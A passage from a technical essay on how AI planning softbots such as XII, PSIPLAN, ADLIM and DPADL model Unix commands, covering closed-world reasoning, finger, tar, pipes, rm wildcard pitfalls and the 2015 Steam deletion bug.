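The list of files stays complete when a file is created, because the softbot adds the new file as it updates its facts. The list of lengths becomes incomplete if the new file's length is missing. Deleting a file or moving it out of the directory shortens the list but leaves it complete. Deleting every file in the directory creates LCW even where there was none, because the softbot can then record the directory as empty.

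These updates can cause conflicts inside a plan. Suppose the softbot runs `ls -la` to learn the lengths of all the files in `/papers`, and another step then compresses `myfile.txt`. XII can reorder the steps, or add the goal that `myfile.txt` not be in `/papers`, so that its unknown length no longer matters. If the other step instead moves `xii.tex` into `/papers`, XII can also look up that file's length. The table covers only the softbot's own actions, but other users can also make an LCW formula false.

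### Using LCW in plans

When asked to print every file in `/papers`, XII has no single operator whose effect matches the whole goal, so it makes LCW(parent.dir(*f*, /papers)) a separate goal and runs `ls -a` to achieve it. If the output lists `a.dvi` and `b.dvi`, XII replaces the request with two goals, printed(a.dvi) and printed(b.dvi), and plans for each. Without LCW, it could print both files but could not conclude that it had finished.

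The planner also uses LCW to determine when to stop looking. Golden and colleagues give the example of a request for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80. The softbot queries the airline and finds no such flight. Unless its LCW information records that the airline's answer covered all Alaska flights, it will go on to query travel agents, possibly the same agent several times under different phone numbers. The waste grows because each inquiry has preconditions that may take the planner a lot of work to meet.

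XII checks at three points whether LCW already covers a goal. It first checks when it lists the possible ways to achieve the goal, and if so, it leaves out sensing commands. It checks again when a variable gets a value or a command produces new LCW, and once more just before it runs a sensing command. The early checks save the most work, because by the last one the softbot may already have changed directory or obtained permissions for a command that it then skips.

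### How much LCW saved

Golden and colleagues connected XII to the Unix softbot and ran it with and without LCW on two sets of problems. The goals were requests to move files and simple file searches, such as finding a file with more than 5,000 words that contains the word "theorem". The softbot could use `mv`, `ls`, `wc`, `grep` (which searches the text of files) and other commands. It began each experiment knowing nothing, but it kept what it learned from one problem to the next. Each problem was limited to 100 seconds of processor time.

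| Problem set | LCW | Plans examined | Steps executed | Processor seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 problems, 13 solvable | yes | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| 22 problems, 13 solvable | no | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | yes | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | no | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

With LCW, the softbot executed about a thirteenth as many steps on the first set and two-fifths as many on the second. The larger reduction on the first set makes sense because nine of its problems had no solution. A softbot with LCW can establish that it has looked everywhere relevant, while one without it keeps running sensing commands that might find something. In a typical file search, the softbot without LCW ran 16 redundant `ls` commands and 6 redundant `pwd` commands, and the version with LCW ran none.

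The time savings came mainly from the hardest problems. Without LCW, the softbot ran out of time on eight problems in the first set and one in the second. At 100 seconds each, those failures account for about 800 of the 966 seconds in the first set and 100 of the 160 in the second. That leaves about 60 seconds for the 13 problems it completed in the second set, while the version with LCW took 94 seconds for all 14. The totals therefore do not show that LCW saved time on easy problems, and they understate the savings on problems that the softbot never finished without it. Golden and colleagues put the overhead of maintaining LCW at less than 15 percent for each plan explored.

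*Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni, 1997), a later journal paper, gives more favorable figures. Its abstract reports averages of about 2 milliseconds per inference and 1.2 milliseconds per update. It also reports that the technique cut the number of actions by a factor of one hundred, a far larger reduction than the 1994 totals show for either set, but it does not describe the tasks behind that figure.

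According to the same abstract, the method is sound but incomplete, meaning it draws no invalid conclusions but misses some valid ones. The abstract reports that it makes over 99 percent of the "desired" inferences, but does not define "desired" or include the baseline for the figure. The researchers may have counted only the inferences that the planner needed during its tasks, in which case the figure depends on those tasks. That would fit the abstract's claim that incompleteness caused no problems in practice. A rate measured against every conclusion that follows logically from the softbot's information would be a much stronger result. Either way, the figure describes reasoning from stored information and does not measure how often that information was correct.

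The softbots remained hard to scale even with faster inference. Looking back in 2003, Shaked and Weld wrote that XII and its successor needed search rules written for each domain. They judged that the approach worked in principle but did "not scale well" in practice. One difficulty they describe is that running `ls` in many directories can list thousands of files, most of them irrelevant to the goal.

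### PSIPLAN and exceptions

An LCW formula covers either every case or none. Suppose a softbot knows all the PostScript files (a format for printable documents) in `/tex`, then moves a file named `fig` into that directory without knowing its format. The formula is no longer true, so the softbot must discard it, even though only one file is in doubt.

Babaian and Schmolze (2006), in *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning*, identify this as one of two weaknesses in LCW. The other is that its inference procedure is incomplete. Their alternative, PSIPLAN, stores general negative statements with exceptions, which they call ψ-forms. After `ls -a` in `/tex`, it could store:

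[¬In(*x*, /tex) except *x* = paper.tex, *x* = proofs.tex]

This means that no file is in `/tex`, except possibly `paper.tex` and `proofs.tex`. Two ordinary facts establish that those files are there. Without such a fact, an exception means that it is unknown whether the file is there, which is how PSIPLAN represents missing knowledge.

In Babaian and Schmolze's example of an update, a softbot knows that the only files in `/img` are `fig` and `a.bmp`, and that the only PostScript file on the system is `a.ps`, except possibly for files in `/img`. When the softbot moves `fig` to `/tex`, PSIPLAN records the new location and adds `fig` in `/tex` as an exception to the statement about PostScript files. If the softbot then creates `afile` in `/code`, PSIPLAN adds another exception. To find all the PostScript files, the softbot now has to check only `fig`, `afile` and `a.bmp`.

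The exception for `fig` prevents an unsupported conclusion. Before the move, the general statement implied that `fig` was either not in `/tex` or not a PostScript file, which was true because `fig` was somewhere else. If PSIPLAN kept that implication after the move and added the fact that `fig` is in `/tex`, it would follow that `fig` is not a PostScript file, which nobody has checked.

XII can avoid some of the loss by checking the format of `fig` when a plan depends on the LCW formula. But Babaian and Schmolze point out that a suitable sensing command may be unavailable or require too many resources. PSIPLAN keeps the rest of the information without sensing, and they prove that its updates are correct and complete.

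However, PSIPLAN has no conditional effects, so it would need several operators for the different outcomes of `mv`. Babaian and Schmolze say that conditional effects would be easy to add but would make complete planning harder, because the planner would have to consider an action's outcome under different values of the unknown facts. PSIPLAN also cannot represent some LCW formulas in which the same relation appears twice, such as one covering all the files in all the subdirectories of `/tex`.

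Local closed-world reasoning need not rely on incomplete inference. In *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas present a method they describe as sound, complete and tractable, and they say it includes the Washington group's inference procedure as a special case. But if a command's output omits something and the operator treats the output as complete, all of these methods start from a false premise and can reach false conclusions.

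### Files that `ls` does not show

The published `ls` operator avoids one such mistake by sending `ls -a`. Without the `-a` option, `ls` normally leaves out files whose names begin with a dot, such as `.login`. If the operator sent plain `ls` and kept the same effects, the softbot would infer that `.login` did not exist.

Suppose a user asks the softbot to back up every file in a directory and then delete the directory. The softbot runs plain `ls`, backs up the two files listed, and treats the backup as complete. If it then runs `rm -r` on the directory, any hidden files are deleted without a backup. Every command succeeds, so the softbot gets no error indicating that its list was incomplete.

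An accurate operator for plain `ls` would make a narrower claim:

LCW(parent.dir(*f*, /tex) ∧ visible(*f*))

Here `visible` means the name does not begin with a dot. The softbot could then rule out a file named `foo` but would treat `.login` as unknown. The choice of option therefore affects both what appears on the screen and what the author may write in the operator.

### What `finger` can establish

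`finger` looks up information about the users of a computer, including a remote one. Etzioni and Weld write that it is easy to find all the Mitchells at Carnegie Mellon by running `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`. The softbot records the people in the reply, asks the user to choose if there are several, and notes for later that it knows all the Mitchells there. Etzioni and Weld describe this behavior in prose without printing an operator for `finger`. The following reconstruction uses the pattern of the `ls` operator:

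```
finger(?last, ?host)
  preconditions:  satisfy   current.shell(csh)
                  find-out  isa(?host, finger.server)
  effects:        for every person !p with the last name ?last
                  and an account on ?host, there exist
                  a login name !u and a full name !n such that:
                      observe  lastname(!p, ?last)
                      observe  account(!p, ?host)
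                      observe  userid(!p, !u)
                      observe  fullname(!p, !n)
```

The first precondition requires a shell, and the second requires a machine that answers `finger` queries. As with `ls`, the quantified effect gives the softbot LCW, here on everyone named Mitchell with an account on `cmu.edu`. Even if the operator is accurate, this LCW does not extend to everyone named Mitchell at the university. When a user types `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`, the machine at that address receives only the name `mitchell` and may have no record of a Mitchell whose account is on another machine.

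The rules for `finger` servers also allow incomplete answers. The original protocol, the Network Working Group's *Name/Finger* (1977), said that a server should return all possible matches for an ambiguous name and could reasonably accept last names. Zimmerman's revision, *The Finger User Information Protocol*, appeared in December 1991, more than two years before Etzioni and Weld's article. It requires servers to accept login names but says administrators should be able to choose whether an ambiguous name returns every match. Zimmerman's reason is security, since a persistent stranger could use ambiguous names to collect most of the login names on a system.

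Many servers probably did more than this minimum. In one of Zimmerman's examples, a query for `ron` at Rutgers University matched names as well as logins and returned three people named Ron, whose logins were `spinner`, `surak` and `etter`. The softbot's claim about Carnegie Mellon could have been true if the server there did the same and had records for the whole university, but the protocol did not guarantee this.

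Suppose three Mitchells have accounts on a server that matches only login names, and one of them has the login `mitchell`. The server's reply lists only that person. The softbot records that it knows all the Mitchells, infers that there is only one, and sends the budget memos without asking the user. If the user meant one of the others, the memos go to the wrong person.

A refusal can cause the opposite error. Zimmerman requires a server that will not list its current users to report the refusal, and suggests the message "Finger online user list denied". He advises administrators to consider refusing ambiguous names in the same way. A wrapper that looks only for personal records would find none in such a message. If the operator still added its LCW formula, the softbot would conclude that Carnegie Mellon had no Mitchells.

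Details may also be missing. Administrators can limit the reply to a person's full name, which leaves `!u` without a value, so the softbot has no login name to use as an address. The format also varies because the output is, in Zimmerman's words, "designed to be read by people instead of programs". In the Rutgers example, Ron Spinner's entry includes a personal message with its letters arranged in a circle. Servers may also let users attach a program that runs when someone looks them up, so a `finger` query is not always a pure observation.

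The safer operator would record the people in the reply without adding LCW. The softbot would then have to ask the user about every surname, including "Satyanarayanan", Etzioni and Weld's example of a name for which the question would be annoying. A compromise is to add LCW only when the server's administrators have confirmed that it covers the whole institution and returns every match, and the wrapper recognizes the reply as a list of people.

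## Copying, pipes and archives

In *Acting on information*, Golden (1999), by then at NASA's Ames Research Center, looked back on the years he and his colleagues had spent writing operators for the Internet Softbot. He wrote that they had never represented file copying "cleanly or accurately" and had been unable to represent Unix pipes, which feed the output of one command into the next. Commands such as `tar`, which packs files into one archive, were "out of the question". His account is rare first-hand evidence about the operators that the group did not publish.

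### Why copying is hard to describe

The `compress` operator above didn't need to specify the file's owner and permissions, because the model treated the file as the same object throughout and the STRIPS assumption kept those facts unchanged. A copying command leaves two files, and the assumption preserves facts only about the original, so the planner starts with no facts about the copy.

Golden's example is `gzip`, a compression program that can read one file and write its compressed version as a separate output. Suppose the input is a photograph of Yogi, a rock on Mars. A reconstructed operator that tracks five properties would need these effects:

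```
gzip(in, out)
  effects:  for every ?s, when shows(in, ?s):       shows(out, ?s)
            for every ?c, when camera(in, ?c):      camera(out, ?c)
            for every ?t, when date-taken(in, ?t):  date-taken(out, ?t)
            compressed(out)
            length(out) becomes unknown
```

Only the last two lines describe what `gzip` does to the data. The other three repeat facts about the input, and each additional property would need another line. With 30 properties and ten copying commands, the library would need up to 300 such lines, and anyone who added a property would have to revisit all ten operators. If the `shows` line is missing, a planner given the goal of finding a compressed picture of Yogi cannot infer that this output qualifies. The softbot may also have no command that can check this by examining the file.

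Golden calls this a generalization of the frame problem, which the STRIPS assumption solves only for facts about the same object. He considers treating every command as altering its input instead, so that the STRIPS assumption applies again. MVP, a NASA program that planned image processing, worked this way. If the user wants to keep the original, the planner must first copy it, but then the operator for copying needs all the missing lines. The approach also fails for a command that combines many images into one mosaic, because the output is not an altered version of any single input.

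### Why an observational effect cannot describe a pipe

In SADL, the effect of `ls /bin` is roughly:

```
for every ?f there is a ?n, when in.dir(?f, /bin):
    observe name(?f, ?n)
```

Golden points out that this describes `ls` together with its wrapper and leaves out the text that passes between them. That is fine if the softbot itself will use the file names. But `ls /bin | grep zip` sends the text to `grep`, which keeps only the lines that contain "zip", and the planner has no description of that text.

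Golden's new language, ADLIM (Action Description Language for Information Manipulation), describes the text directly:

```
for every ?f:
    parent.dir(?f) = /bin  →  contains-line(name(?f), out)
```

For each file in `/bin` before the command runs, the output contains a line with the file's name. The file's presence in `/bin` is a contingent fact, which can change over time, while the presence of its name in the output is what Golden calls a simple observable, which anyone can check from the data alone, just as they can check that "foobar" contains "foo".

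With a matching operator for `grep`, the planner can work backwards through the pipe. Suppose the goal is to output the name of every file in `/bin` whose name contains "zip". The left side of the goal refers to the start of the plan and stays fixed, while the planner replaces the right side one command at a time:

| Stage | What the right side requires |
|---|---|
| goal | the name is a line in the final output |
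| back through `grep` | the name is a line in `grep`'s input and contains "zip" |
| back through `ls` | the file is in `/bin` and its name contains "zip" |

The last row is the same as the left side of the goal, so the pipeline achieves the goal. Golden states a theorem that this backward reasoning is sound and complete. He also notes that the planner can work forwards from the left side, or in both directions at once.

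The arrow in this goal runs only one way, so the output can include extra lines. `ls /bin` alone would also achieve the goal, since a list of every file includes those with "zip" in their names. Golden's example is a list of addresses to block, made up of everyone who has sent a message with "MAKE MONEY FAST" in the subject line. A file with the address of every correspondent would satisfy the one-way goal. ADLIM therefore has a strict form, which requires the output to contain a line if and only if the condition holds.

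The printed effect also does not account for hidden files. Golden intends it for `ls` without options, which omits them, but the effect specifies a line for every file in the directory. If the output is piped to `wc -l`, which counts lines, the planner will take the result as the number of files in the directory, and this count will be too low whenever there are hidden files.

### Inputs, outputs and frame effects

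An ADLIM operator declares its inputs and outputs. An output does not exist before the command runs, and an input may not exist afterwards. `ls` has an output but no input, so Golden calls it a source. A command with an input but no output is a sink, and one with both, such as `grep` or `gzip`, is a filter.

The effect `frame(x, y)` removes the need to list shared properties. It means that whatever was true of `x` before the command is true of `y` afterwards, unless another effect of the same command contradicts it. In Golden's definition, for every relation p:

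p(y) after the command ⇔ p(x) before it, unless the command has another effect on p(y)

A similar rule applies to functions such as length, with two exceptions. One-to-one functions do not carry over, because two files cannot share a unique identifier. Functions that have `x` as their value do not carry over either. For example, if `paper.tex` is the main file of a thesis, copying it should not make the copy the main file, since a thesis has only one.

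The reconstructed `gzip` operator becomes:

```
gzip
  input:    file in
  output:   file out
  effects:  frame(in, out)
            compressed(out)
            length(out) becomes unknown
```

This operator also covers properties added to the model later, but omitting a line causes a different kind of error. In the longer version, a missing line left the planner without a fact about the output. Here, if the author forgets the line about length, `frame` gives the compressed file the length of the original, which is usually false.

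### Copying a directory with `tar`

Golden's main example copies a whole directory tree to another machine:

```
tar cf - . | rsh target-host '(cd target-dir; tar xf -)'
```

The first `tar` packs the current directory, which the dot stands for, and sends the archive into the pipe. `rsh` runs the quoted commands on the other machine, where `cd` enters the destination directory and the second `tar` unpacks the archive there. Golden prints an operator for each use of `tar`, which appear here in simplified notation:

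```
tarc(?dp)
  output:   tarfile out
  effects:  for every file ?f on this machine whose pathname
            is ?dp followed by ?lp, there is a record !r with:
                frame(?f, !r)
                host(!r) = none
                contains(out, !r)
                pathname(!r) = ?lp
  execute:  tar cf - ?dp

tarx(?dp)
  input:         tarfile in
  precondition:  pathname(current directory) = ?dp
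  effects:  for every record ?r in in with pathname ?lp,
            there is a file !f with:
                frame(?r, !f)
                host(!f) = this machine
                pathname(!f) = ?dp followed by ?lp
  execute:  tar xf -
```

`tar` works through subdirectories and the directories inside them, but the operators avoid describing that recursion. They rely on the fact that a file is somewhere inside a directory if its full path begins with the directory's path. For a file in the subdirectory `figures`, they predict:

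| Property | Original | Record in the archive | New file |
|---|---|---|---|
| pathname | `/home/ann/thesis/figures/plot.ps` | `figures/plot.ps` | `/backup/figures/plot.ps` |
| host | Ann's machine | none | target machine |
| owner | Ann | Ann | Ann |
| group can write | true | true | true |
| contents | a plot | the same | the same |

The operators set only the first two rows. The two `frame` effects supply the rest, and would also supply any other property in the model.

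### How complete are the `tar` operators?

Golden says the two operators omit "some minor details" but are "essentially complete". That is fair if Ann copies her own readable files, with no links among them, into an empty directory, but the omitted details matter more in other cases. The comparison below describes the usual behavior of `tar`, which varies with the version and options.

If an ordinary user unpacks an archive, the new files normally belong to that user. Suppose Ann archives and unpacks her directory, which includes a file that belongs to her co-author Bob. The operators predict that Bob will own the copy, but Ann will own it. A planner that needs to run `chmod` on the copy would then wrongly conclude that Ann's softbot lacks permission.

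**Permissions.** Unpacking usually applies the user's default restrictions, so a file that co-authors could edit may become read-only for them. The problem is more serious if Ann cannot read one of the files. `tarc` has no precondition about reading, and it predicts a record for every file. The real command normally prints an error, skips the unreadable file and continues. By default, a pipeline's exit status is that of its last command, so a softbot that checks only this status may see a success. If the next step deletes the original directory, Ann loses the only copy of the skipped file.

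**Links.** Unix lets one file have several names, but these operators cannot describe such a file because `pathname` is a function, which allows each file only one path. A symbolic link is a small file that stores the path of another file. `tar` normally copies the link without the file it points to, and the stored path may not exist on the new machine.

If `/backup` already contains a `paper.tex`, unpacking normally replaces it. The `tarx` operator creates a new file but has no effect that deletes the old one, so under the STRIPS assumption the model ends up with two files at the same path on the same machine. The model of `mv` omits overwriting in the same way, but with `tarx` the error can occur for every file in the archive.

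The command that `tarc` runs can also produce results that differ from the effects listed for `tarc`. `tar` generally records names as the user typed them, so if given `/home/ann/thesis`, it stores the whole path rather than just the part after `thesis`. Some versions drop the leading slash, and the files then end up under `/backup/home/ann/thesis`. Versions that keep the slash may write to `/home/ann/thesis` on the target machine instead of to `/backup`. The pipeline avoids the problem by using a dot instead of the full path.

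ADLIM could express most of the corrections. One more line in `tarx` would set the owner, and a quantified effect like the one in the `mv` operator would delete existing files with the same path. But with `frame`, as with the STRIPS assumption, the author gets no sign that a correction is missing.

### An earlier model of pipelines

*How to Print a File* (Selfridge, 1988) treated the programs in a pipeline as operators eleven years before ADLIM. Selfridge's program, ESP, worked out how to print a file on Unix. In one example, `troff` converts a document into typesetting commands, `dpost` translates pages 1 to 9 into PostScript, `postreverse` puts the pages in order, and `lpr` sends them to a laser printer. ESP represented the data as a single object with a set of types, one for each kind of text in it. Each translator changed the set, and each printer accepted only data of a specific type.

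This model avoids the copying problem in the same way as MVP, because one object passes through the whole pipeline. Types are also enough to find a chain of translators whose output the printer accepts. But a nine-page PostScript file and a ninety-page one have the same type, so types alone cannot establish that the user will get the pages requested. ADLIM's operators can relate individual lines or pixels of the output to the input, but someone has to specify those relations.

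Selfridge reported that ESP met almost all of his goals for it, but he acknowledged gaps in its model. ESP assumed that every translator could run in a pipeline, which `latex` and `dvi2ps` could not do until he embedded them in other programs. It also did not represent the several log files that `latex` creates. He concluded that a better system would need a model of the whole environment, including the file system, the terminal and storage allocation.

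### What NASA did with the idea

*DPADL* (Golden, 2002) presents a language of the same name, developed from ADLIM for processing scientific data. Its syntax resembles Java's, and it replaces `frame` with the keyword `copyof`. This corrects a fault in `frame`, which gave a copy every relation that involved the original. If `paper.tex` was waiting in a printer's queue, ADLIM would treat its copy as queued too, and a softbot asked to print the copy could conclude that it had nothing to do. Whoever wrote an operator had to exclude each such relation explicitly. Golden's `tarx` operator contains no such exclusion, so under ADLIM's rule it implies that the archive contains the unpacked files as well as the records.

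`copyof` passes on only the attributes of the object itself. The queue is an attribute of the printer, so the copy does not inherit a place in it. However, *A Domain Description Language for Data Processing* (Golden 2003) lists a file's owner among its attributes, so a `tar` operator in DPADL would still predict the wrong owner for Bob's file unless the operator overrode that attribute.

Actions in DPADL can create new files and other objects but cannot alter existing ones, a restriction that Golden says would be easy to lift. This restriction lets the planner treat a plan as a network in which the outputs of some actions feed the inputs of others, without checking whether parallel branches interfere. Golden also requires that a command's real results match its stated effects, but concedes that there is "no way to verify this requirement" in DPADL or in any other planning system that executes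 its plans.

NASA used DPADL in IMAGEbot, a softbot that produced data for ecological forecasting. In a paper in Bulitko and Koenig's *Proceedings of the IJCAI 2005 Workshop on Planning and Learning*, Golden and Wanlin Pang describe tasks such as making fire forecasts from satellite images and weather station readings. Locating files and converting formats could take scientists longer than the analysis. IMAGEbot took a description of the desired data, found a chain of programs to produce it, and ran them. It mixed planning with execution because new data kept arriving and expected data sometimes did not. The ban on altering existing files suits this work better than it suits a shared Unix directory, since each program mainly derives a new file from older ones. Researchers still study data pipelines as a planning problem. Paul and Regli (2026) present a planning domain in which the user specifies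 the sources and the desired outputs, and the planner builds and schedules the pipeline between them.

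## Wildcards, options and file names

When a user types `rm *`, the shell normally replaces the asterisk with a list of file names, then starts `rm` with those names as its arguments. An operator for `rm` describes only what happens after that, so a softbot also has to predict the list to predict the effect of the whole line.

### From the typed line to the argument list

The Open Group sets out the shell's work step by step in POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems. The shell divides the line into words and then processes them in this order:

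1. It replaces a tilde with a home directory, `$name` with the value of the variable `name`, and `$(command)` with the output of that command. It also works out any arithmetic.
2. It splits the results of those replacements at spaces, tabs and line breaks, except inside double quotes.
3. It replaces each word that contains a wildcard with the matching file names.
4. It removes the quotation marks.

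After expansion, the first word is the command's name and the rest are its arguments. The shell passes this list to the operating system, which starts the program. `rm` receives no record of which arguments the user typed and which came from a variable or a wildcard.

In *Understanding the POSIX Shell as a Programming Language*, Greenberg contrasts the shell with ordinary programming languages, which evaluate an argument to a value. The shell substitutes text for text, so the contents of a variable can change the number of arguments. If `f` contains `old draft.tex`, then `rm $f` passes two names, `old` and `draft.tex`, while `rm "$f"` passes one. If `f` is empty, `rm $f` passes no names and `rm "$f"` passes one empty name.

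Softbots face the same problem because they also send text to a shell. In the single-file `rm` operator, `?n` is the text to type. If a file is named `old draft.tex`, a softbot that sends `rm old draft.tex` will try to delete two other files, `old` and `draft.tex`. A file can even be named `*`, and a softbot that tries to delete it by sending `rm *` will also delete other files in the directory. The executor can prevent both errors by quoting every name. The published `wc` operator does not include the text that Rodney sent to the shell, so it doesn't show whether Rodney quoted names.

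### Two ways to model `rm *`

A language with quantified effects can treat `rm *` as a single operator that deletes every file in the current directory. This reconstruction has the same form as the earlier one for `chmod g+r *`:

```
rm-all(?d)
  preconditions:  current-directory(softbot, ?d)
                  writable(?d)
  effects:        for every ?f, when isa(?f, file) and in(?f, ?d):
                      ¬isa(?f, file)
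                      ¬in(?f, ?d)
```

Rodney's goal manager sent the planner a separate goal for each file. The set of files came from the user's request, written in the Rodney Action Language, in which an `ls` action could bind a variable to a set of objects. To empty a directory, Rodney would list it and then plan a separate `rm` for each file, without using a wildcard. Etzioni and colleagues considered this effectively the same as giving the planner a universally quantified goal. But the two approaches can lead to different results, and neither always matches `rm *`.

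**Dot files.** An asterisk does not match a leading period in a file name. *glob(7)*, the Linux manual page on wildcards, states that `rm *` will not remove `.profile`. The operator above predicts that it will, and the earlier `chmod g+r *` operator has the same error. Adding the condition `visible(?f)` would correct both. Rodney's result depends on the command behind its `ls` action, which Etzioni and colleagues do not specify. Plain `ls` skips the same files as the asterisk, while `ls -a` would lead Rodney to delete more than `rm *` does.

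**Subdirectories.** The asterisk matches the name of a subdirectory but not the files inside it, because it cannot match a slash. Without further options, `rm` prints an error for the subdirectory, skips it and continues with the other names. The operator predicts the correct deletions but not the error. A softbot that takes the error to mean the whole command failed will keep the deleted files in its model.

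Rodney's separate commands avoid that confusion, since each error concerns one file. But its `ls` action returned objects, which may have included subdirectories. If the goal were to remove all of them, the planner might choose `rmdir` for a subdirectory and first delete everything in it to meet the precondition. To prevent this, the request would have to limit the set to files.

**No matching files.** The operator predicts that the command succeeds and changes nothing. Rodney would have an empty set, so it would have no goals and send no commands. The real result depends on the shell. According to *glob(7)*, the original Unix rule produced an empty list, but POSIX leaves an unmatched pattern as it is, so `rm` looks for a file named `*` and reports that it does not exist. In tcsh, an extended C shell, an unmatched pattern is an error, according to the manual chapter *Filename substitution*.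 The published `ls` operator requires the C shell, so the softbots may have encountered this error. In each case the softbot may receive an error even though its goal was already true.

The shell can also fail to find files that exist, because it needs permission to read a directory to match names there. Austin Group's *pathname expansion errors*, a report from the body that maintains POSIX, notes that existing shells treat a lack of permission as no match. A softbot that can enter a directory and write to it, but not read it, could delete `paper.tex` by name but not with `rm *`. The operator for `rm *` therefore needs the precondition `readable(?d)`, which the single-file operator does not need.

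The quantified effect covers whatever is in the directory when the command runs. If someone adds `new.tex` after the softbot plans `rm *` but before it sends the command, the operator correctly predicts that the command will delete it. A file created after the shell has made its list survives, but that interval is usually very short. Rodney's list would be out of date for longer, and any file created between the `ls` and the last `rm` would survive.

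For deletion, this is the safer kind of error. It is less safe for another request that Etzioni and colleagues print, in which Rodney must keep all the files in a directory readable and writable by the group. The request runs `ls` before the goal to maintain is stated, and they do not explain whether Rodney repeated the listing. If Rodney listed the files only once, it would miss a file that a co-author added the next day.

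### A directory with five entries

Suppose the current directory contains the dot file `.notes`, the subdirectory `figures`, and the files `-r`, `paper.tex` and `refs.bib`. A user could create `-r` by mistyping a command.

The user types `rm *`. The line has no variables and no quotation marks, so only the third step changes anything. The shell leaves out `.notes` and sorts the other names. The order depends on the user's language settings, as the POSIX text quoted in the forum thread *Is result of globbing in sh sorted?* explains. If the shell sorts by character code, the hyphen comes before the letters, and the command becomes:

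```
rm -r figures paper.tex refs.bib
```

The `rm` program treats its first argument as the option `-r`, which makes it delete directories and their contents. The table compares the operator's prediction with this result and two alternatives. The comparison for Rodney is based on the assumptions that the `ls` action used plain `ls`, that the request covered only files, and that the softbot sent each name exactly as it appeared.

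| Entry | Predicted by `rm-all` | Result of `rm *` | Result of Rodney's separate commands | Result of `rm ./*` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `.notes` | deleted | remains | remains | remains |
| `-r` | deleted | remains | remains, with an error | deleted |
| `figures` | remains | deleted with its contents | remains | remains, with an error |
| `paper.tex` | deleted | deleted | deleted | deleted |
| `refs.bib` | deleted | deleted | deleted | deleted |

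The operator predicts the wrong result for three of the five entries, and `rm *` reports success. Worse, the command deletes the subdirectory that the operator predicts will remain.

Rodney would send `rm -r` to delete a file named `-r`. That command has an option but no file to delete, so it fails with an error. If the file were named `-f`, Rodney would send `rm -f`, which under the current standard does nothing and reports success. Rodney would then record the file as deleted even though it still exists.

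In the last column, each name starts with `./`, which stands for the current directory, so `rm` does not parse `./-r` as an option. OpenBSD's manual page for `rm` recommends this prefix for removing a single file whose name starts with a hyphen. It also gives `rm -- -f`, where the two hyphens mark the end of the options. With either form, adding `visible(?f)` to the operator would make it correct for all five entries, but the operator would still not predict the error about `figures`.

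A different sort order can change the result of `rm *`. Under some language settings, the shell ignores the hyphen at first when sorting and puts `-r` after `paper.tex`. A version of `rm` that accepts options only before file names would then delete the file `-r` and leave `figures` in place. GNU's version, common on Linux, normally accepts options anywhere and would still delete `figures`. A softbot would need the names in the directory, the user's language settings and the version of `rm` to predict what `rm *` does here.

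### How options multiply operators

Even when the user types an option deliberately, it changes what the operator must contain. In the 2024 edition of POSIX, The Open Group (2024) describes `rm` as a series of checks on each argument. The main cases are as follows, assuming that the user has the necessary permissions on the directories:

| `x` before the command | `rm x` | `rm -i x` | `rm -f x` | `rm -r x` |
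|---|---|---|---|---|
| a writable file | deletes it | asks first | deletes it | deletes it |
| a read-only file | asks first if input comes from a terminal, otherwise deletes it | asks first | deletes it | same as `rm x` |
| a directory | error | error | error | deletes it and its contents |
| does not exist | error | error | success, no message | error |

The operator for `rm -f` does not need the precondition that the file exists. If the command succeeds, the file is absent afterwards, but `rm` may not have deleted anything. Some older versions also suppressed errors about files they could not delete, so with those versions the file may still exist after `rm -f` succeeds.

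If the user answers no to `rm -i`, the file stays, but the command can still report success. An operator that lists `¬isa(?f, file)` as an unconditional effect would then put a false fact in the model. The effect has to depend on the user's answer, which the planner does not know in advance.

`rm -r` needs a quantified effect that covers everything below the directory, including dot files, because the program reads the directory itself instead of relying on the asterisk. The command also needs write permission on every non-empty directory in the tree. If one of them is read-only to the user, `rm` reports an error and continues elsewhere, so a failed command may still have deleted most of the tree. `rm` deletes a symbolic link but leaves the file or directory it points to.

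When `-i` and `-f` are both given, the last one takes effect, so there are three ways to handle prompts. Each can occur with or without `-r`, which gives six operators. The 2024 edition adds `-d`, which deletes empty directories, bringing the total to nine. An author could instead write one operator with the options as arguments and use conditional effects, but would still have to work out the conditions for each case.

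A softbot cannot always be sure which options it is using, because a user can define an alias that replaces a command's name. A common alias replaces `rm` with `rm -i`, which prompts for confirmation before deleting a file. The softbot sends `rm paper.tex` and expects the file to be deleted, but `rm` may read the softbot's next command as the answer to the prompt. If it does, the file stays because the answer is not a yes, and the next command never runs.

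### The Steam updater

In January 2015 a shell script in Steam, Valve's game distribution program, deleted the personal files of several Linux users. Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* reproduces the original bug report, which the user keyvin posted on 14 January. He had moved his Steam folder to another drive and left a symbolic link in its old place. Steam would not start and could not find the folder when he pointed it to the new location. After a crash and a restart, Steam reinstalled itself and seemed to work. He then found it had deleted everything he owned on the machine, including the contents of a three-terabyte backup drive. He had most of his important files in the cloud and called the loss "a huge hassle".

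According to Hackaday's *How A Steam Bug Once Deleted All Of Someone’s User Data* (2024), a second user, doofy, lost files after starting the script directly with debugging turned on. He was the first to point out the line responsible. It belonged to a function that cleared Steam's folder before a fresh installation, and CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files* reports that the programmer had written "# Scary!" above it. The relevant lines were:

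```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
...
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line is meant to find the folder that contains the script. `$0` is the name under which the script started, and `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it. The script tries to `cd` into the resulting directory and, only if that succeeds, prints its full path, which becomes the value of `STEAMROOT`. In *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, which proposes a tool to catch such errors before a script runs, Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025) trace how this can fail. If the script's name contains no slash, `${0%/*}` removes nothing, and `cd` tries to enter the script file itself.

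| Stage | Started as `/home/ann/steam/steam.sh` | Started as `steam.sh` |
|---|---|---|
| `${0%/*}` | `/home/ann/steam` | `steam.sh` |
| `cd` | succeeds | fails |
| value of `STEAMROOT` | `/home/ann/steam` | empty |
| pattern given to `rm -rf` | `/home/ann/steam/*` | `/*` |
| arguments that `rm` receives | the visible entries in Steam's folder | `/bin`, `/etc`, `/home`, `/media` and the rest of the root directory |

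The variable becomes empty because `cd` fails. Virtual Curiosities says instead that `${0%/*}` itself becomes empty when there is no slash, which is wrong because removing a pattern that does not match leaves the text unchanged.
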